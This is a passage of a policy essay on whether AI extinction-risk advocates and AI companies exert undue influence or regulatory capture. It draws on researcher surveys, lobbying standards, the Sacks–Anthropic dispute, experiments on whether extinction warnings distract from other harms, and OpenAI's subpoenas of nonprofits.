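In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 51 percent of the 1,489 published AI researchers who answered, or about 760 people, put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. That count doesn't depend on the views of people who didn't reply, and it is too large for a handful of advocacy groups to account for. The concern also predates the campaigns of 2023. AI Impacts' survey in summer 2022, before ChatGPT, found a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, and the 2016 survey found 5 percent for "extremely bad outcomes".

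The surveys show that some AI researchers outside the lobby and its clients worry about extinction. Advocates may still have persuaded some of them, since books and conferences on the danger predate the first survey. Most respondents gave the disaster far less than an even chance, so the surveys don't show that experts expect AI to destroy humanity.

Researchers agree even less about policy. In the fourth survey, 72 percent wanted more AI safety research. But when AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. An advocate who cites the 10 percent median in support of a slowdown is drawing a conclusion that most respondents did not draw.

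Surveys can't show whether the concern is correct. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Their estimates of an unprecedented event are still guesses, however many of them reply. Asking language models doesn't help either. When Kauk put the same question to 241 models from 33 developers, they estimated the risk at about 10 percent, probably in part because they had learned from the published surveys.

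## Deciding whether influence is undue

X-risk advocates have changed some government decisions, and many researchers outside their lobby share part of their fear. Their influence could still be undue, or it could be entirely proper, because officials need advice and most people who offer it want something. A useful standard has to let people tell fair influence from unfair without first settling who is right about AI.

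### Three standards and five questions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for lobbying in 2010. Under these principles, governments should give interested groups fair access, publish who lobbies whom about what, and enforce rules of conduct. A 2024 revision extended them to less direct kinds of influence. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites related OECD advice on preventing policy capture, which also recommends outside checks on officials. All of this advice concerns procedure, so whether a group follows it does not show whether the group is right about AI.

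In *Ethics in Congress* (1995), the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguished ordinary corruption, in which an official takes a personal benefit, from institutional corruption, in which the benefit helps the official do the job. A campaign contribution, the usual example, becomes corrupting when the official does the donor a service in return under conditions that tend to damage the institution's procedures, even if nobody has a bad motive.

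A free AI fellow gives a senator's office expertise but gives the senator nothing personally. To show undue influence on Thompson's account, a critic of the Horizon fellowships would also have to show that the office provided an improper service, such as an early look at a bill that other groups could not get. Nobody has published evidence of such a service.

The strictest standard comes from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Carpenter argued that anyone who alleges regulatory capture should do three things:

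- state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted with that intent, and did enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which only makes regulation less useful. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) credits them with a definition of capture that covers influence by special interest groups as well as by the regulated industry. Under that definition, a donor who owned no part of any AI company could still capture a regulator.

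Together these standards suggest five questions to ask about any campaign:

1. Did the advocate disclose who was paying?
2. Did the advocate stand to gain from the policy?
3. Could opponents answer before officials decided?
4. Did the campaign displace other concerns?
5. Would the reasons persuade an official if no money came with them?

A bad answer to one of them is seldom enough. Most campaigners stand to gain something, and many good arguments reach officials in private.

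### Would licences protect the leading firms?

The oldest accusation of regulatory capture against x-risk advocates is that licences for advanced AI would protect the companies already in the lead. Mark Zuckerberg described the mechanism in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. He said that a large company like Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller one might struggle (quoted in Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, 2026).

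Suppose that complying with a licence costs every developer $5 million a year. If the rule covers companies of all sizes, it hurts the smallest most, because $5 million is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, 0.8 percent for one that takes in $600 million, and 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million.

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Mike Levine replied for Open Philanthropy that the rules he had in mind would not cover the smallest companies at all. California's SB 53 works roughly this way, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

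Levine's reply works for a start-up that intends to stay small. A start-up that wants to catch up with OpenAI will eventually have to cross the threshold, and will then pay a larger share of its revenue for the licence than OpenAI does. But by then it will also be spending heavily on computing. If a training run costs $1 billion, a $5 million licence adds half a percent to that cost, which is unlikely to decide whether anyone enters the market.

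Licensing delays could matter more than licence fees. Suppose a challenger is four months behind the leader. If the licensing agency takes six months to approve each new model, the gap stays at four months. If it takes six months for a company it knows and ten for a newcomer, the gap doubles to eight. Whether licences entrench the leaders therefore depends largely on how much discretion the agency has and who advises it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that policymakers who know little about AI turn to those who know more, often the dominant companies.

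The charge that companies lobby for regulation to keep out competitors has less historical support than its popularity suggests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because of the danger of capture, but it observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new rules for this purpose in recent decades. They have more often taken advantage of existing rules.

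### What policy experts saw companies doing

Another kind of capture works in the opposite direction, when an industry weakens rules or prevents them altogether. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked which kind worried people in AI policy more. They interviewed 17 congressional staff, academics, grant-makers and think-tank researchers, mostly American, in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone who was working for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time.

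Most interviewees feared that industry would get regulation that was too weak, or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. An economist thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. A think-tank executive said that AI developers had little to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public.

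Interviewees also said which channels of influence mattered most:

| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

X-risk advocates use most of these channels too, so the list doesn't distinguish corporate lobbying from advocacy for a cause. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy so far. They also disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. A licensing rule that prevented accidents and kept out start-ups would serve that goal at the expense of others, such as innovation and competitiveness.

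RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center carried out the study with money from RAND's supporters, and the centre's known donors include Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn. Wei was a fellow at the centre. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that such a team would be inclined to find that industry pressed for weak rules. But the interviewees included people with no obvious stake in x-risk advocacy, such as a researcher in AI ethics, and the paper labels each interviewee's statements with a code number.

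Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles about AI regulation and found 11 recurring arguments that companies and officials used to justify it. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is needless red tape (15). Fear of extinction was not among the 11, even though part of the sample came from the months around the Bletchley Park summit. This is some evidence that companies resist regulation mostly by calling it harmful rather than by warning of extinction. But the study covers only what the news reported, mostly through Reuters, and labelling the articles required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators had chosen exactly the same mechanisms of capture for only 21 of the 100 articles.

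### David Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture more often than anyone else in public life. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was attacking a proposed industry body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. The day after the midterms, McHugh and colleagues listed his worry about capture among the morning's news.

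On 13 September 2026, after Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together, Sacks argued in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could slow down without anybody's permission. He said he would support them if they did. If they insisted on their preferred regulation first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length.

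This test can't reliably identify a bluff, because a company that sincerely feared AI could also refuse, since stopping alone might hand the lead to a rival it trusted less. Sacks thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have no such rival. Amodei evidently disagrees. He wanted the government to enable the talks because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

Carpenter's test gives a clearer result. It requires policy to have moved towards the company's interest, and so far little has. Congress has passed no licensing law. The Trump administration has also treated Anthropic in a way that a company that had captured its regulator would be unlikely to be treated. In June 2026 it banned the export of Anthropic's two newest models, after the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to Reason.

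California's SB 53 is a better candidate for undue influence. It requires large developers to publish safety plans, which Anthropic already did. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to require what they already do, since this costs them little and forces competitors to match it. Other interviewees worried that voluntary policies like Anthropic's were setting the agenda for regulation. Anthropic therefore had a motive to endorse SB 53, but that doesn't show that the law harms the public, and California's academic advisers had recommended similar measures.

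Anthropic's stated positions are mixed evidence about its intent. Its co-founder Jack Clark opposed licences in 2023. In July 2024 the company asked Scott Wiener to remove the proposed state division for advanced models from SB 1047, which a company hoping to capture a regulator would be unlikely to do. In July 2025 it proposed a federal transparency rule that would exempt smaller developers, and suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in annual revenue. When Sacks accused it of seeking regulatory capture that October, Amodei pointed to the exemption for smaller companies in SB 53. But in September 2026 he asked Congress to require outside audits, which would supervise companies more closely than the transparency rule alone.

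Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost, whereas liability grows with the damage a product does. It criticizes Amodei's essay for not mentioning liability. This suggests that one way to detect capture in a future bill is to check whether it protects companies from lawsuits if they pass an audit. A company would have a strong commercial reason to accept audits in exchange for that protection, and the public would have an equally strong reason to object.

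Sacks says METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Amodei named METR as the kind of group that could place evaluators inside AI companies. Sacks may be exaggerating, but a policy analyst told Wei and colleagues that AI auditors attend the same events as the companies they assess, and that this probably influences them a little. If a company chooses its own auditor, the auditor also has a reason to please it. A government could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

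### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

The displacement charge is that warnings about extinction take attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian made the same complaint about Congress.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into steps and finds most of them weaker than they look. In one version of the charge, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distracts people from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. It also notes that companies have recently shown strong concern about immediate harms because these affect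 their brands.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge of distraction on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how serious they would be.

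Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms:

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier study | Repeated in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
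| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, about three would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study clearly points towards displacement. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, and the effect disappeared in the larger third study. In every group of that study, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

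The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about years of repeated coverage, and much weaker evidence about legislatures. Participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, but legislatures have limited time. If a Senate committee has ten days for AI hearings and spends six on extinction, it has four left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves the question open for institutions.

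Evidence from institutions is mixed on whether concern about extinction displaces attention to AI's other harms. Biden's executive order addressed both, covering discrimination and workers' rights as well as reports on the largest models. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose predecessor grew out of the alarm of 2023, does not work on bias. But ministers announced that limit in 2025, when they were emphasising national security, and might have imposed it even if nobody had mentioned extinction. A researcher could test this properly by comparing the hours of hearings and staff assignments on each subject before and after the campaigns of 2023.

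Competition for money is a separate question from competition for attention. Dustin Moskovitz's grants for AI risk reduced the money for research on bias only if he would otherwise have funded that research, and he might have given more to global health instead. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that researchers on the safety side sometimes deny that they are better funded. It also reports that the two camps support many of the same policies, including stronger accountability for companies. When one camp wins a law that both support, it can serve the other camp too.

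### The accusation as a weapon

People who allege undue influence often want influence themselves. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later funded Leading the Future. They also cite research on Boston, where accusations that taxi companies had captured their regulator helped to legitimise deregulating the trade when ride-hailing companies arrived.

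In September 2026 American officials directed the accusation at effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission, and his under-secretary Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini interpreted the campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. She said the movement was an easy target because a 2024 survey found that 70 percent of its members leaned left, 75 percent were white, and their average age was 32.

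The officials were also parties to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over its contracts, and the Pentagon stood to gain if the public saw the company as serving a strange ideology. None of the quoted remarks addresses whether AI is dangerous or identifies an improper act by a funder. Tim Stretton and David Skaggs made a much better criticism in 2023, when they objected to a specific arrangement and proposed rules for it.

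OpenAI's subpoenas are a harder case, because OpenAI was using them to ask a legitimate question. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice. Calvin made it public that October. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas. OpenAI issued them in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who had sued over the company's plan to change its nonprofit structure.

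Calvin said OpenAI had demanded Encode's private messages about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, the Midas Project, said the company wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices he had spoken to about the restructuring. Both said Musk did not fund them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief that supported Musk's position. He said this raised questions about who was funding the group, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation.

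Kwon's concern about funding was reasonable, because the court and the public would have had good reason to want to know if a rival had secretly paid for the nonprofits' campaign. But Encode's messages about a California safety bill had little to do with whether Musk was funding Encode or whether OpenAI's restructuring was lawful. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, publicly expressed unease about the company's conduct.

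How someone seeks information about a group matters as well as what they ask. A public register makes every group disclose the same facts at a similar cost, whereas a subpoena reaches only the groups a litigant chooses. A nonprofit with a handful of staff then has to find a lawyer to answer a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if OpenAI only wanted information, other small groups could reasonably conclude that criticising it was expensive.

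### Four campaigns compared

The table applies the five questions to the main x-risk funders, Anthropic, Leading the Future and the Omidyar Group, which funds AI-ethics research. The Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative helps fund the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Abeba Birhane works.

| Question | X-risk funders | Anthropic | Leading the Future | Omidyar Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed? | Mostly: big grants are public, but voters could easily miss who paid for Senate fellows | Partly: its gifts are known, but Public First Action hides most other donors | Partly: its super PAC names donors, its nonprofit need not | Yes, in the lab's 2026 paper |
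| Stood to gain? | Some: Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic | Yes, though rules would also burden it | Yes: its donors invest in AI or help run OpenAI | No obvious commercial gain from this work |
| Could opponents answer? | Yes for open letters, not for private drafts | Yes for public endorsements, not for private meetings | Yes in New York, where rivals outspent it; less so for poorer candidates | Yes: the paper sets out its method and evidence |
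| Displaced other concerns? | Possibly in legislatures; no consistent effect on the public | Possibly, by making its own practices the model | Yes, if it succeeds in blocking state laws on many harms | Unknown |
| Persuasive without money? | Partly: many researchers see some risk, fewer want a slowdown | Yes for incident reports, which academic advisers also backed | Partly: a single national rulebook has a real case, but most of its ads ignored AI | Partly: lobbying is well documented, an "emergency" less so |

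Leading the Future has the weakest answer to the charge of displacing other subjects. People who campaign on extinction risk may crowd out those subjects by accident, whereas a federal law that overrode the states could stop states from acting on them at all. Its defenders would say that Congress could then deal with the same harms once for the whole country, but the strength of that reply depends on whether Congress would do so.

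Anthropic does worst on gain and fairly well on reasons, which is common for companies that support regulation. The private drafts are the most troubling entry for the x-risk funders. When Jeff Alstott's licensing plan circulated in Congress in 2023, opponents who didn't know about it could not point out its flaws. Publishing the plan and naming the funders of Alstott's research would have answered most of this objection.

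### Dismissing a claim for its origin

Townhall's essay on capture traces the support for Jacob Coxon after he left Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. It reports that Coxon once received a scholarship from Good Ventures, and that the first three accounts to promote his post belonged to people whose groups had received money from a fund connected to Tallinn. If these details are right, they help explain why so many people saw the post, but they have no bearing on whether AI companies are taking reckless risks.

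The source of a claim matters more when readers have to take the claim on trust. If Coxon had described something only he had seen inside Anthropic, readers would need to know about his honesty and his connections. If he was arguing from published evidence, they could check the evidence. Similarly, readers don't need to trust Sacks to assess his point that two leading companies could slow down by themselves, but they do need to trust him to accept his claim about METR's ties.

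Investigations into origins can also get facts wrong. A Townhall essay says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first big funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as one of several other investors. The essay's broader point still holds, since both men fund work on AI risk, but the error shows why a list of connections needs the same checking as any other evidence.

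### Scrutinising only one side

If 40 percent of the groups on each side of the dispute have an embarrassing financial tie, a journalist who examines 50 x-risk groups and five industry groups will find 20 ties on one side and two on the other. All 22 ties may be real, but they will give the false impression that x-risk groups are more compromised.

Much of the published evidence comes from searches of this kind. Wei and colleagues studied only the influence of companies, and said so, as did Birhane and colleagues. Politico investigated Open Philanthropy in depth, though its reporter Brendan Bordelon later wrote about the technology companies that helped pay for congressional staff. Funders of AI-ethics research have received much less attention than either the companies or Open Philanthropy, so the Omidyar Group's clean column in the table may partly reflect how few people have looked.

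Scrutinising both sides equally may show that one is more at fault than the other. Industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. A fair search of lobbying contacts would therefore probably find many more by companies than by x-risk groups, and it would be wrong to even out the totals for balance.
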